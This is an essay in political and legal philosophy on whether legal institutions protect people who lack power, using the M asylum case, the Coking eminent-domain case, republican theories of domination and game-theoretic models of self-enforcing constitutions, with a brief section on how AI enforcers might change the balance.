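# Can legal institutions protect people who lack power, and does that protection depend on who commands enforcement?

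## The claim that law can protect people who have no power

The rule of law is the principle that public rules bind everyone in a country, including officials, and that ordinary courts can hold anyone who breaks those rules to account. People often value it because law lets a weak person keep what a strong person would like to take. Political philosophers have argued over that reason since at least the seventeenth century, because courts rely on other people to enforce their decisions, and whoever commands those people may not want the decisions enforced.

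A British case from 1991 shows the difficulty. A teacher from Zaire, whom the courts called M, reached London in September 1990 and claimed asylum. He said he had encouraged a strike at home and that his jailers had whipped and beaten him for it. According to the House of Lords judgment *In re M* (1993), a doctor found scars that fitted his story, some deafness, spinal trouble and a real risk of suicide. The Home Office, the immigration ministry, did not believe him and booked him on a flight for the evening of 1 May 1991.

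Judges had already refused M twice, the second time at about 4.55 that afternoon. New lawyers took his case to another judge, Mr Justice Garland, at 5.25. Garland wanted a proper hearing the next day and believed that the ministry's barrister had promised to keep M in the country until then, though the barrister did not think he had promised anything. A government solicitor telephoned the ministry to stop the removal, but M's plane left at 6.30. M then spent nearly three hours in Paris between flights, still in the custody of the ministry's escort, and officials decided not to intervene. Soon after midnight, Garland wrote an order at his home requiring the Home Secretary to bring M back and to look after him in the meantime.

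Officials complied with the order for most of a day. A private secretary rang the Foreign Office in the night, an embassy official found M at Kinshasa airport, and M had a seat on a flight out at 9 p.m. But at 4 p.m. officials told the Home Secretary, Kenneth Baker, that Garland, the judge, had no power to give the Crown such an order. Baker agreed, subject to further legal advice, that M should stay where he was, and the ministry cancelled the seat. Officials at the airport took down two addresses from M and did nothing to protect him. The next day Garland accepted that he had lacked the power, but he also held that the ministry had given him an undertaking, and because of that a junior minister decided to bring M back after all. Nobody could reach M at either address. He contacted his lawyers once from Nigeria and then disappeared again.

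In July 1993 the Lords held that Garland's order had been valid all along and that the Home Secretary, in his official capacity, was in contempt, meaning he had disobeyed a court. No British court had found a minister in contempt before this case. As a result, the Home Office had to pay M's legal costs, according to Hansard for 27 October 1993. M was still missing when the Lords gave judgment.

### From a right to an officer

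A right, as used here, is a claim that public rules give a person against others, including the government. M had a right on paper throughout that story. A right in practice requires more: after somebody breaks the rule, a chain of people must reliably see the matter through to the end. A lawyer brings the claim, a judge rules and issues an order, the person in charge decides to obey, and an officer physically carries out the order. Enforcement is the last part of that chain, the use or threat of force, fines or jail to make people do what the rule or order requires. The enforcers are the people, or increasingly the machines, that do this.

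Rights vary considerably in how many links they need, as an American case shows. Vera Coking, a widow of about seventy, owned an old boarding house in Atlantic City beside a casino belonging to the developer Donald Trump. Reason's *Nanny State* (1997) reported that a state agency valued her land at $251,250 and gave her thirty days to accept or face condemnation (compulsory purchase by the state), although another developer had offered her $1 million in 1983. The agency meant to give the plot to Trump for parking. Coking won in court, lost on appeal, and won again on 20 July 1998. "I didn't believe before, but I do now," she said of justice, in Deseret News' *Widow trumps Donald in bid to keep house*. The judgment, in FindLaw's text of *Casino Reinvestment Development Authority v. Banin* (1998), rested on the agency's contract, which did not bind Trump to use the land for parking. The judge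 likened that to "a blank check". He said he would readily have approved the purchase if the contract had bound Trump, and that the agency was free to rewrite the deal and sue again.

| Link | Who could break it for M | Who could break it for Coking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The rule | Parliament, by changing asylum law | The state legislature, by letting the agency take land on wider grounds |
| The claim | His first lawyers, who failed to file papers for an appeal | Anyone able to outspend her over four years of litigation |
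| The ruling | The judges who refused him | The appeal court that reversed her earlier win |
| The order | Government lawyers who thought it void | Almost nobody, since the judge simply threw out the agency's case |
| The decision to obey | The Home Secretary | The agency, by redrafting the contract and starting over |
| The physical act | The escort, the embassy staff | Nobody had to act; officials had only to leave her house alone |

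The bottom rows explain much of the difference in outcome. M needed his opponent's own staff to act quickly in another country. Coking needed the state not to use its force for a rich neighbour, and a court can bring that about by refusing permission. But the danger to her also came from the state. The Institute for Justice, whose lawyers joined her side in December 1996, complained in *Atlantic City Condemnation* that Trump did not have to bargain with her because a government agency would get the land for him.

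### The worry about relative power, and the two claims

Coking was the weak party even though her house was worth a great deal of money. Legal protection is supposed to address this worry. Power over other people seems to be relative, depending on how much a person can bring to a dispute compared with the other side. Thomas Hobbes made a related point in the 1650s. In the passage on worth in his chapter on *Power*, he wrote that a man's value "is not absolute" and depends on how much others need his power, so a good general is valued more in wartime than in peace.

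If that is right, rising living standards do not give people power. Suppose, crudely, that a person with wealth $a$ wins a dispute against an opponent with wealth $b$ with probability $a/(a+b)$. Multiplying everyone's wealth by ten leaves that probability unchanged. If she starts with $a=1$ and he starts with $b=9$, and her wealth then doubles while his grows tenfold, her chance of winning falls from 10% to about 2%, even though she is twice as rich.

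The *substitution claim* is the reply that she needs no power of her own, because institutions can protect a person however little power she has. In the chapters of his Second Treatise that appear in *Of Property and Government*, John Locke explained how this could work. People without a government lack a settled and known law, an impartial judge, and a power to carry out the sentence. Someone in the right has only "his own single strength", which is usually too little. So people pool their strength, and the whole society then defends each member's property. At its strongest, the claim is that a rule and a finding that somebody broke it trigger the use of this pooled strength, and that neither depends on how strong the victim is, so $a$ drops out of the toy formula.

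M's case partly supports this claim, although it appears to count against it. Lord Woolf, who gave the main speech in the House of Lords, observed that ministers ordinarily obey the courts so faithfully that judges seldom need to order them to do anything and can simply declare what the law is. This was part of his explanation for why the courts had never had to decide the question of ministerial contempt. When officials quietly comply, a weak claimant's success is less likely to appear in the law reports, so famous cases tend to make legal protection look worse than it is.

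The *relocation claim* is that all this only moves the question of relative power to whoever commands enforcement, meaning whoever can order, pay, replace or reprogram the enforcers. Locke thought that a man exposed to the arbitrary will of one person who commands 100,000 others is much worse off than a man exposed to 100,000 separate individuals. He added that, however good the laws between subjects are, property is insecure if "he who commands those subjects" can take what he likes. At its strongest, the relocation claim is that pooling puts a weak person in more danger, because a neighbour who gets hold of the commander can use everybody's strength against her instead of only his own.

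The legal theorist Paul Gowder offers a modern version in the chapter *The logic of commitment* (2016). He argues that the rule of law survives where people with enough wealth, arms or votes want to uphold it, and so it tends to protect those people. In ancient Athens, male citizens could together force officials to follow the law, and the law treated even poor male citizens as equals. Women, slaves and resident foreigners lacked that power and did not get the same rights. Gowder writes that law "helps preserve preexisting mass power, but does not create it ex nihilo". He acknowledges that the chapter's claims go beyond his evidence, and Athens alone cannot show whether the excluded groups lacked rights because they lacked power or the other way round.

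The groups whose protection is in doubt are minorities, in the sense that they cannot get their way against the rest of society by their own votes, wealth or arms. Such a group can be large, as the women of Athens were, and a handful of billionaires would not count. Minorities in this sense have little leverage, meaning little they could withhold or threaten to give others a reason to respect them.

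### Dependence, discretion and emptiness

People who say that law "only" relocates power may mean any of three things, and evidence against one often does not refute the others.

The mildest is *dependence*, the claim that protection needs someone who has force and will use it. In the best-known version, Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (Renascence Editions text) that "Covenants, without the sword, are but words" and have no strength to secure anyone. Hardly anybody disputes this, at least for rights that someone is determined to violate. Locke listed the power to execute sentences among the purposes of government. Dependence is also compatible with the substitution claim, since enforcers might act on the rule every time, out of duty, habit or concern for their pay, without asking whether the person in front of them matters.

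*Discretion* is the stronger claim that protection lasts only while whoever commands the force wants it to. In *Of Common-Wealth*, the second part of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argued that the sovereign is not subject to the law because he can repeal any law that troubles him, "and consequently he was free before". This inference is too quick, because judges and constables must still follow the old rule until it is repealed, and if repeal needs several people's agreement, no one of them was free before. Lord Templeman rejected the Hobbesian view in M's case, saying that it would leave the executive obeying the law "as a matter of grace". Yet in the same judgment Lord Woolf wrote that the Crown's relationship with the courts "does not depend on coercion". He thought it inappropriate to fine a ministry for contempt, so the judges declared a duty but left Parliament to decide whether breaching it would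 have any further consequences. It would count against discretion if a commander tried to withdraw protection and failed because other people would not go along.

The most radical version is *emptiness*, the claim that the right adds nothing to the commander's interest, so anyone who knew that interest could predict the outcome without reading the law. James Madison, the main drafter of the American Bill of Rights, can sound as though he believed this. In *Federalist 48* (1788) he doubted that "parchment barriers" could keep the branches of government within their limits. He applied the same phrase to bills of rights in a letter to Thomas Jefferson of 17 October 1788. He wrote that he had seen Virginia's violated every time it stood against a popular current. He attributed this to who holds the force. Under a king, the people are potentially stronger than the ruler, and a charter of rights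 can rouse and unite them. In a republic the majority has both the votes and the force, so a minority it oppresses has no stronger party to turn to.

Madison accepted much of the case for discretion, but he still thought written rights were useful. He believed that solemnly declared principles slowly become part of what the public believes and then "counteract the impulses of interest and passion", and that a bill of rights gives people something to appeal to when officials, rather than majorities, overstep. M's case also suggests that legal protections can have some effect. The Home Office wanted him gone throughout and never changed its mind about his asylum claim, yet it arranged his return once because of a court order and tried to do so again because of a judge's finding. The law changed what the ministry did, but too late and too weakly to save him.

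One can defend the claim that legal rights are empty by replying that ministers have an interest in being seen to obey judges. But if "interest" is defined that broadly, no behaviour could count against the claim. A fair test requires describing the interest of whoever commands enforcement without mentioning the right, and then checking whether the right makes a difference.

### Why AI reopens the question, and what could answer it

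Until now every government has needed large numbers of people to do the work it taxes and to carry out its orders, and AI may change both. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the opening post of a series called *Classical Liberal AGI*, expects AI systems to outcompete humans economically and concludes that humanity's entire stake in the future would then depend on today's laws, contracts and property rights surviving. This is the substitution claim applied to all of humanity, which would be in Coking's position. A reader commented on the post that governments have respected people partly because the state's power depended on their labour, and that AI would end this dependence. Gowder calls such a change a "power-shifting shock". For example, a king who learns to run a central army no longer needs his nobles, and the law that protected them becomes unstable. AI systems that enforce orders would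 be a shock of this kind, since M's escort and the embassy staff could at least in principle have refused their superiors' orders, and a machine might not.

No single kind of evidence can decide between the two claims. Philosophical argument can show whether the claims are coherent and whether safety that depends on someone else's will is worth having, but it cannot show how often commanders defect. Formal models can show when a ruler with an army would benefit from obeying a court, but their conclusions are only as good as their assumptions about what rulers want and what soldiers expect of each other. Laboratory experiments can change a single feature, such as whether the victims can communicate, but the stakes are a few dollars and no one is armed. Statistics across countries involve realistic stakes, but places with strong courts also tend to have citizens with money and votes, so it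 is hard to tell whether the courts or the money and votes protect people. A case history can follow each link in the chain, as with M, but only for cases that somebody found worth recording. Live conflicts between courts and governments show officers deciding under real pressure, before anyone knows the outcome. A test of whether an AI system refuses an unlawful order is evidence about that system as its developer trained it, and may reveal little about the same system after a commander has had it retrained.

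## Philosophical arguments: protected by law, or at the mercy of its enforcers

A shopkeeper is safe from a thief because a police officer would stop him. But an officer strong enough to do that is also strong enough to rob her, so somebody has to restrain the officer. Perhaps his chief does, but then somebody has to restrain the chief. This regress of guardians makes the relocation claim hard to dismiss, because each guardian who makes the shopkeeper safer from the one below could also harm her. Wherever the chain stops, her safety seems to depend on the last guardian.

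### Where the chain of guardians ends

Hobbes thought the chain of enforcers had to end with somebody whom nobody restrains. In chapter 29 of *Leviathan* he argued that putting the law above the sovereign requires a judge with the power to punish him, and that this judge then becomes the real sovereign. Someone else would then be needed to punish the judge, and so on without end. So Hobbes told people to accept one ruler, or one assembly, with nobody above it. They would be safe from each other but exposed to the ruler, which he thought worthwhile because he considered civil war worse than almost any government.

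The philosopher Jean Hampton, in *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986), objected that no such ruler can exist on Hobbes's own assumptions. One man cannot physically overpower a country, and Hobbes himself believed that "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", by plotting or by joining with others. A sovereign has power because other people obey him, and Hobbes let those people keep the right to save their own lives. They therefore have to judge whether obeying still serves them, and the sovereign rules only while enough of them think it does.

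The shopkeeper has no real choice, a defender of Hobbes could reply, because soldiers would punish her for disobeying. But fear of punishment cannot fully explain why the soldiers obey, since a soldier has reason to fear other soldiers only if they would obey orders to punish him. Hampton's objection therefore applies more strongly to enforcers than to ordinary subjects. A ruler can survive the contempt of most of the population as long as soldiers expect one another to obey.

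If even the sovereign depends on others, the chain of enforcers need not have a top. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), the economist Leonid Hurwicz argued that guardians can check one another in a circle. For example, a judge can jail a police officer, a legislature can remove the judge, voters can remove the legislators, and the officer can arrest a voter who stuffs a ballot box. But the guardians can also cooperate in taking bribes or in denying protection to one group of people. Which of these happens depends on what each guardian expects the next one to do, and game theorists have modelled those expectations in detail.

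### Why a kind master is not enough

Even if such a circle works and nobody ever robs the shopkeeper, it matters whether she is secure or merely lucky in her guardians. In *Domination and Subordination*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2026) bases his account of freedom on this difference. He belongs to the republican tradition, which is named after the Roman Republic. The Romans contrasted a slave, who depended on a master's will, with a free person, who could make a standard range of choices regardless of what anyone else wanted.

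On Pettit's account, someone interferes with a person's choice by removing an option, changing it (for instance by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these things. One person *dominates* another if he can interfere more or less at will, even if he never does. The standard example is a kindly master who lets his slave do anything the slave likes. Pettit argues that the slave is not free, because he acts by the master's permission and the master can change his mind. The slave would be free if freedom only meant that nobody interferes. In Pettit's modern version, an employer could fire a worker for what she says about the government but lets her say what she likes at election time, so she still speaks only because her employer is willing to let her.

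M was in the same position while officials were arranging his return to London, because Kenneth Baker could still stop it.

People can also interfere without dominating. The Oxford philosopher Thomas Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, illustrates Pettit's view with a drinker who gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and makes the friend promise to return it only at 24 hours' notice. If the drinker asks for the key tonight, the friend interferes by refusing, but on terms the drinker set. Pettit hopes law can work similarly, with everyone sharing equally in control of the restrictions they live under.

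On Pettit's account, law would give people a status and not just good treatment. It would define the basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house and making contracts, and protect everyone equally in exercising them. The protection is enough if people can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere. Pettit does not require total insulation, and the prospect of being shunned is sometimes enough to restrain a rich neighbour. But nobody's good character counts as protection, because people can lose it, and then only an outside check remains.

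The regress then returns, because a state that can hold back the neighbour can interfere with everybody. Pettit answers with a circle in which the state protects citizens from each other, and the citizens together control the state through elections, protest, civil disobedience and, in the last resort, revolution. The old slogan "the price of liberty is eternal vigilance", which appears in *The Republican Moment* (2025) on the American Philosophical Association's blog, sums up the citizens' part.

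### Whether any crowd dominates anyone

Simpson argues that this circle of state and citizens contradicts itself. Citizens who together can restrain a modern state can also overpower any individual citizen, and nothing outside the group prevents it. So if the citizens cannot control the state, the state dominates everyone, and if they can, they collectively dominate everyone.

He builds the argument on a slave with three masters, any two of whom could overpower him, but none alone. One master wants to attack, and the other two refuse out of kindness. The slave is plainly at the mercy of those two. If the hostile master becomes kind as well, the slave is safer, but only because one more person has become kind, and Pettit does not count that as protection. In Simpson's realistic version, a strong young Dalit (a member of the castes that others once called untouchable) carries a knife and draws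 water from a well that the upper castes also use. He can beat a lone attacker, but not a group. Then every villager sincerely comes to reject caste. He now draws water without fear, but only the villagers' convictions protect him, and they could give those up.

Simpson concludes that nobody, including kings and generals, can be free in Pettit's sense, and that everyone has to rely on other people's civic virtue. He argues that social disapproval, which might protect people without anybody deciding to protect them, deters too few thieves and murderers on its own, so somebody has to choose to punish them. He allows that machines may perhaps become "sources of unintentional protection", but says that people are not. But somebody would still have to build and command the machines.

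Pettit and the political theorist Frank Lovett replied to Simpson in *Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit 2019). They set out his argument in ten steps and attack only the fifth, the assumption that any people who might team up already have a team's power. In their example, a woman jogs through a park every evening past the homes of many people, any two of whom could overpower her together. Two residents who both want to attack her still cannot do so as a pair until each knows what the other wants, each knows that the other knows, and both can see an obvious plan, such as a time and a place. In a healthy society, anyone who asks around for a partner also risks finding none. Until the two residents meet those conditions, they are only a potential team, and Lovett and Pettit deny that a potential team dominates anyone.

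They explain the people's power over a government in the same way. In a robust democracy, everyone knows that protesters against an unconstitutional government would get support, and civic groups know how to organise it. Nobody has similar grounds to expect support for an attack on a random citizen, and anyone who proposed one would probably face opposition from the same groups.

The reply defeats Simpson's claim that every large group dominates everybody, but it offers much less reassurance to a minority. Attackers rarely have shared knowledge and an obvious plan when the victim is a random jogger, but they have both when a whole society already knows whom it looks down on. In Lovett and Pettit's own example, a black customer walks into a café in the American South in the early twentieth century, and every white customer knows that if one of them orders him out, the others will help to throw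 him out. The white customers can act together without having planned it. Lovett and Pettit want governments to make this sort of cooperation harder. But if the same customers also elect the sheriff, the remedy requires help from the people who pose the threat.

Lovett and Pettit also admit that, in the case of the three masters, a slave may have good reason to fear masters who could easily team up. They call this fear that domination will arise, rather than domination, but the label makes little difference to somebody who wants to know whether he is safe. They find it plausible that citizens of existing democracies would reliably rally against an abusive government where institutions are good, and they hope the same is true elsewhere.

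### What the outside check consists of

A small model clarifies what law adds to goodwill. In *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, Ingham and Lovett (2019) imagine that A can intervene to stop B from doing something, such as leaving her house. Let $v$ be how much A values stopping her, and let $c$ be how much he loses by intervening. If he intervenes, B does best to give up, so A ends up with $v-c$. If he leaves her alone, she goes out and he ends up with 0. He therefore intervenes whenever $v>c$.

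A kindly master has a low $v$ today, but Ingham and Lovett ask what he would do at other values of $v$, including unlikely ones. If $c$ is small, an ordinary change of mood would be enough to make him intervene. If $c$ is a long prison sentence, only a deranged A would lock her in, and they think it is usually reasonable to ignore that possibility. The law can then constrain him sufficiently without making kidnapping impossible. M had weak protection by this measure, because even a minister who was not deranged might risk a finding of contempt and a bill for legal costs.

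But a statute makes $c$ high only if police would arrest A and a court would convict him. In a note, Ingham and Lovett observe that a master's power over his slave likewise depends on the foreman, the courts and the officers who back him. A man who commands the police faces a much smaller $c$ than his neighbours do, so the model does not refute the relocation claim, which is about such people.

Ingham and Lovett must also judge which motives are safe to ignore. Moen (2023), in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, thinks that republican freedom might be possible, but that its requirement of protection is too vague to say for certain.

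Pettit's starting point still holds, because a person whose safety depends on one man's mood is worse protected than a person who would stay safe if that mood changed. Simpson's claim that every potential crowd dominates everybody does not hold, but he is right about the narrower point that no further guardian can force the last guardians to guard. Citizens who could rally to a victim's defence may stay at home, depending on their own convictions, habits and interests.

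### Inferiority instead of danger

Niko Kolodny, a philosopher at Berkeley, thinks republicans have misdescribed what is wrong with the kindly master. As Pettit presents Kolodny's 2023 book, the deeper complaint is subordination, which means standing below another person in a social hierarchy. A person can be subordinate because somebody dominates her, because she has less power over third parties than others have, or because people give her less respect for no good reason. The people involved must also register the inequality, either because the stronger one uses or endorses his power or because the weaker one submits to it. Pettit points out that a master could then end the subordination by refusing to use or endorse his power. Pettit designed his own theory to deny that a master's restraint is enough.

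Kolodny also holds that a person can be inferior only to another natural person, and that ranking her below a collective body is a category mistake. If he is right, someone who depends on a court is not inferior to anyone in the way he thinks matters most. This is a plausible account of equal standing, but it has little bearing on safety. M was in danger because a ministry could put him on a plane, and he would have been in the same danger even if every official there had regarded him as an equal.

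Kolodny also makes a stronger objection, which Simpson endorses, to the republican claim that an equal share of influence over the state saves a citizen from domination by it. One vote among millions gives her no control over anything, even if everyone else's share is just as small. A million people voting together may control a government, but a lone citizen or a group that always loses does not.

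### Rights or votes

*Rights and Votes*, by the legal scholar Daryl Levinson (2012), treats rights and votes as two ways constitution writers can protect vulnerable groups, including those that always lose politically. A right forbids an outcome, such as the majority closing a minority's churches. A vote, in Levinson's broad sense, gives the group more power over the decision, through the ballot, reserved influence in a legislature or the ability to block a law. Either can substitute for the other. In the segregated South, the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, had to decide whether to put its resources into access to the ballot or into stronger substantive rights.

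Madison distrusted written rights and relied mostly on votes in this broad sense. Levinson describes the central idea as a large republic with so many competing interests and religious sects that no stable majority could easily capture the government and oppress the rest. This helps even a minority with few votes, because its enemies have trouble agreeing on anything else.

Votes give a group some influence over many issues but guarantee victory on none, while a right can guarantee victory on a few. So a sect that mainly fears a ban on its worship has reason to want a right. People have more reason to want votes if their interests are spread across issues like taxes, schools and road building, and nobody could list those interests in advance.

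Whether votes can protect a group also depends on its size. Suppose a law needs a share $q$ of the votes to pass. A group with share $s$ can block it alone only if $s>1-q$. Under a two-thirds rule, that takes more than a third of the votes. To give a veto to a group of 2%, the rule would have to demand more than 98%, and then every other group of that size could block every law until somebody paid it off. Levinson counts such holdout power among the drawbacks of protecting minorities through votes. Very small groups therefore need rights, and individuals need them most. No sensible voting rule would have saved Vera Coking's house. People outside the political community also need rights, as M did, since he had no vote in Britain. Levinson also discusses letting a group govern itself instead of taking part in the common decision, but that is hard to arrange for people who live scattered among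 others.

The usual argument for votes is that they protect a minority for longer than rights do, because a hostile majority can override a right, whereas a minority with enough votes to block the majority can defend itself repeatedly. Levinson adds that groups may need political power to preserve and enforce their rights. But somebody has to enforce voting rules too. Black Southerners had a constitutional right to vote from 1870, and officials prevented most of them from using it for much of the following century. So the protection a group gets from votes also depends on the people who register voters, guard the polling places and count the ballots.

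Rights and votes can also strengthen each other. Levinson notes that people may need rights before they can exercise political power meaningfully. Speech and assembly are examples, since a group that can meet and publish can look for allies. If others enforce a powerless group's rights today, the group may therefore have more power later. Rights do need power behind them, but that power does not have to be the group's own when it needs help.

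### Why the strong might enforce a weak person's rights

Gowder explains why other people might supply that power. In his account, the rule of law is partly a technology that lets many people coordinate against a powerful few. No citizen can restrain a ruler alone, so each wants to know that others will act too. Law gives them shared norms and beliefs about when to act. They can rely on each other only if they keep upholding the law when it is inconvenient, so each citizen has a reason to defend even provisions they mildly dislike. In return, others defend the provisions that citizen cares about most.

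A weak person can benefit from this arrangement without contributing to it. Gowder observes that his immunity from arbitrary police beatings does not shrink when his neighbour gains the same immunity, whereas one person's larger share of land or money can leave less for others. He therefore expects governments to distribute legal immunities more equally than wealth. He also expects law that serves a broad group to survive more shocks than law that serves a narrow one. In his example of the king with a new central army, the nobles may try to recruit the middle class, and the law may come to cover that class too. If the nobles fail, the result may be dictatorship.

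But the strong still have only a weak reason to protect people they do not need. Gowder compares Athens to the United States, which he says had the rule of law for whites only before the abolition of slavery and, to a lesser extent, afterwards. He also accepts that very unequal law can last for centuries if no crisis tests it, so his theory does not imply that a neglected group will eventually be protected.

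It follows that a weak person's best protection is a rule that strong people cannot withdraw from her without weakening it for themselves. Such a rule protected M, an asylum seeker from Zaire. If the House of Lords had let a minister ignore a court order about him, it would have been hard to explain why ministers had to obey orders about anybody else. A rule that explicitly covered only asylum seekers would have protected him much less, since most voters could scrap it without losing any protection themselves.

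Adding other people to the toy formula for disputes, $a/(a+b)$, lets it express the conclusion. If they would add strength $s$ to the weak person's side when her opponent broke the law, her chance of winning is $(a+s)/(a+s+b)$. With $a=1$ and $b=9$ as before, help of $s=90$ raises her chance from 10% to 91%, and it stays at about 91% even if she loses all her own strength, so that $a=0$. Protection therefore need not depend on a person's own strength, as the substitution claim holds. But if $s$ also falls to zero, her chance is zero however well Parliament drafted her rights, and if the 90 join her opponent instead, her chance is 1% even with $a=1$. Protection must therefore depend on someone's strength, which establishes dependence, the mildest form of the relocation claim, but leaves discretion and emptiness open. Those depend on whether $s$ stays near 90 when $a$ falls to zero, meaning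 that the people who hold the force would still use it for someone who has nothing to offer them.

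## Models of why those who command force obey the law

A ruler with an army can break any law at least once. Whether he tries depends on how he expects other people to respond, and their response depends on what they expect of one another. Game theory studies choices like these, in which each person's best move depends on what everyone else does. Its models can show when people who command force would have a reason to use it on behalf of someone who has nothing to offer them.

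A rule is *self-enforcing* if those able to break it have reason to keep it, given what they expect others to do. Such a rule needs no further guardian, so it would be one way to end the regress of guardians.

### A ruler and two groups

The political scientist Barry Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, modeled the protection of rights as a game between a ruler and two groups of citizens. The ruler first decides whether to respect everyone's rights or violate someone's. Each group then decides whether to challenge him. A group that challenges him loses something by doing so, and the challenge succeeds only if both groups join.

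Suppose, for illustration, that the ruler collects 2 in lawful taxes, each group keeps 8, and he can seize another 6. Resisting costs a group 1. Successful resistance restores whatever he took, but a group that resists alone fails.

| What happens | Ruler | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The ruler obeys the law | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| He takes 3 from each group and nobody resists | 8 | 5 | 5 |
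| He takes 6 from B and nobody resists | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| He takes 6 from B, gives 2 of it to A, and nobody resists | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| He takes anything and both groups resist | 0 | 7 | 7 |

If he robs both groups, each wants to resist as long as the other does, since 7 is better than 5. But a group that resists alone ends up with 4, so each does nothing if it expects the other to do nothing. Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning that nobody could do better by changing only their own choice.

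The ruler can more easily rob only B. A has 8 if it stays at home and 7 if it helps B, so it stays at home whatever B does, and B has no reason to fight alone. If the ruler gives A a share of what it takes, helping B leaves A worse off by 3 instead of 1.

The groups have more reason to help each other if the game repeats every year. Suppose both believe that if either fails to help the other, neither will ever help again, and the ruler will then take 3 from each of them every year. By helping B, A gives up 3 now and saves 3 in each later year. Helping is worthwhile for A if it values each year at least half as much as the year before. A ruler who foresees this obeys the law from the start, even though A and B care only about themselves.

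But A may expect the ruler to keep paying it. A then gets 10 a year by staying at home and only 8 by keeping its pact with B, so even a very patient A won't help B. The ruler has a reason to keep paying, because A could join B if he stopped. This arrangement can last indefinitely, and B can't end it alone.

### What a shared rule adds

Even groups that want to help each other may disagree about what counts as a violation. A tax that looks like robbery to B may look fair to A, so B can't count on A's help. A public rule, such as a ban on taxes that Parliament has not approved, adds no force of its own, but it gives both groups the same test. It also lets each group know that the other has seen the breach and expects it to act. *Consolidated Democracy, Constitutional Stability, and the Rule of Law* (Naqvi, Neumärker and Pech, 2018) describes Weingast's constitutional standards as "red lines"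 that coordinate opposition.

Weingast applied his game to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. Many Tories had tolerated royal moves against their Whig rivals, but James II then turned on the Tories too, and leaders of both parties invited William of Orange to intervene. The Declaration of Rights that followed in 1689 listed things a monarch must not do. Weingast (2005) observed in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* that constitutions often form out of such crises. A crisis can show two rival groups that either could be the ruler's next target.

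### The minority whose help nobody needs

We can add a small group, C, whose help does not affect whether a challenge succeeds. The ruler robs only C. A and B could still bring him down, and each would lose 1 by doing so, but C could never protect them in return.

Suppose A and B both believe that abandoning C would end their own pact. By helping C, A loses 1 this year but avoids losing 3 in every later year. Helping is worthwhile even if A values each year only a quarter as much as the year before, so C is safe however weak it is. But suppose A and B would go on defending each other whatever happened to C. They would then each lose 1 by helping C and gain nothing, so they leave C to the ruler.

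Both sets of beliefs are self-enforcing. The substitution claim is therefore right that a group with no leverage can be safe, even among selfish people. But C's safety depends on whether A and B can agree on a narrower rule that excludes C. Agreement is easier if an obvious distinction, such as skin colour or citizenship, already separates C from the rest.

A constitution can be very stable for the people whose cooperation sustains it and do little for anyone else. According to *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, which applies the theory to the first century of the United States, American constitutional democracy was self-enforcing by about 1800 except on the issue of slavery. After the Civil War settled that issue, self-enforcing democracy re-emerged "for white males".

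Gowder calls citizens' commitment to upholding even inconvenient law "a double-edged sword". It helps C if the law already covers C, but it also helps to keep in place any law that is against C.

### How likely resistance has to be

The ruler's side of the problem comes down to one probability. As an illustration, let him get 2 by complying with the law, 8 by violating it unopposed, and 0 if other people's refusal to go along brings him down. Call the probability of that last outcome $p$. A violation is then worth $8(1-p)$ on average, and he commits it when

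$$8(1-p) > 2, \quad \text{so when } p < 0.75.$$

A violation is worth 0.8 to him at $p=0.9$, so he obeys, and 5.6 at $p=0.3$, so he violates the law. He would also violate it at $p=0.6$, even though refusal would then probably bring him down, because the prize is much larger than what he gets by obeying.

Anything that helps people see a violation, agree that it is one and expect each other to act raises $p$. Secrecy, vague rules and buying off one group lower it. A ruler who gives away 2 of his 8 reduces the value of a violation to $6(1-p)$, but if the gift also lowers $p$ from 0.9 to 0.3, that value rises from 0.8 to 4.2. Replacing officers who might refuse orders with machines that would not refuse could also lower $p$.

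Citizens can also change the threshold. If the most a ruler can gain by violating the law is 4 instead of 8, a $p$ of 0.5 is enough to deter him. This fits Weingast's remark, quoted by Econlib, that all successful constitutions "lower the stakes of politics". But a ruler who expects prison for earlier crimes as soon as he obeys the law may get 0 from complying, which gives him a reason to violate it at any $p$ below 1.

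Powerful citizens may not want $p$ to be as high as possible. Ertürk (2019), in *Elite Collective Agency and the State*, points out that elites have to deter the state from abusing its power while relying on it to discipline defectors among themselves. If they weaken the ruler's forces enough to be safe from him, those forces may be too weak to protect them from each other.

### When ordinary people do the enforcing

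Someone has to say what the shared rule means in a new case, and people have to be willing to act on the answer. Hadfield and Weingast (2014) worked out what this requires when there are no police, in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*. In their model, a seller deals with two buyers year after year and can sometimes profit by cheating. They note that the buyers could equally be citizens and the seller a sovereign. The seller still gains from cheating if only one buyer refuses to trade for a period, but a boycott by both would deter him.

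The buyers can't talk to each other, and each has a private view of what counts as cheating, so they need a public source, such as a court or the Law Speaker of medieval Iceland, to label conduct as a breach or not. A buyer also loses something by boycotting, even when the seller has cheated only the other buyer. She will join only if the things she minds count as breaches under the public rules often enough to make it worthwhile. If either buyer drops out, the boycott no longer deters the seller, so whoever makes the rules can't ignore either of them.

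Hadfield and Weingast derive much of what people call the rule of law from this need for help, without assuming that anyone values fairness for its own sake. The rules have to be public, clear and stable, or a buyer can't tell whether the other buyer will join her. Nobody can list every future dispute in advance, so she must also be able to predict new rulings from old ones. And she needs a hearing, because she may know things about her case that nobody else does.

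They also conclude that the rules must do away with systems of privilege, but the model supports only the weaker claim that everyone whose help is essential must do better with the rules than without them. Suppose boycotts cost each buyer 1 a year and preventing a wrong is worth 1 to its would-be victim. A buyer would then support rules that each year prevented two wrongs against her and eight against the other buyer. In the model the only alternative is no deterrence at all, so someone who would suffer badly from disorder has reason to accept poor terms.

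Hadfield and Weingast limit the conclusion to people who are essential to enforcement. A third buyer whose boycott the seller would not notice gains nothing from decentralised enforcement. Decentralised enforcement therefore helps weak people whom others need, such as poor farmers in a militia, much more than it helps an asylum seeker like M.

Hadfield and Weingast doubt that the rule of law is feasible if a state agency with a monopoly on force does all the enforcing. They note that ancient Athens had a good deal of legal order without a specialised enforcement agency. They reason that with a professional police force, fewer people's help is essential to enforcement, so the law needs the consent of fewer people.

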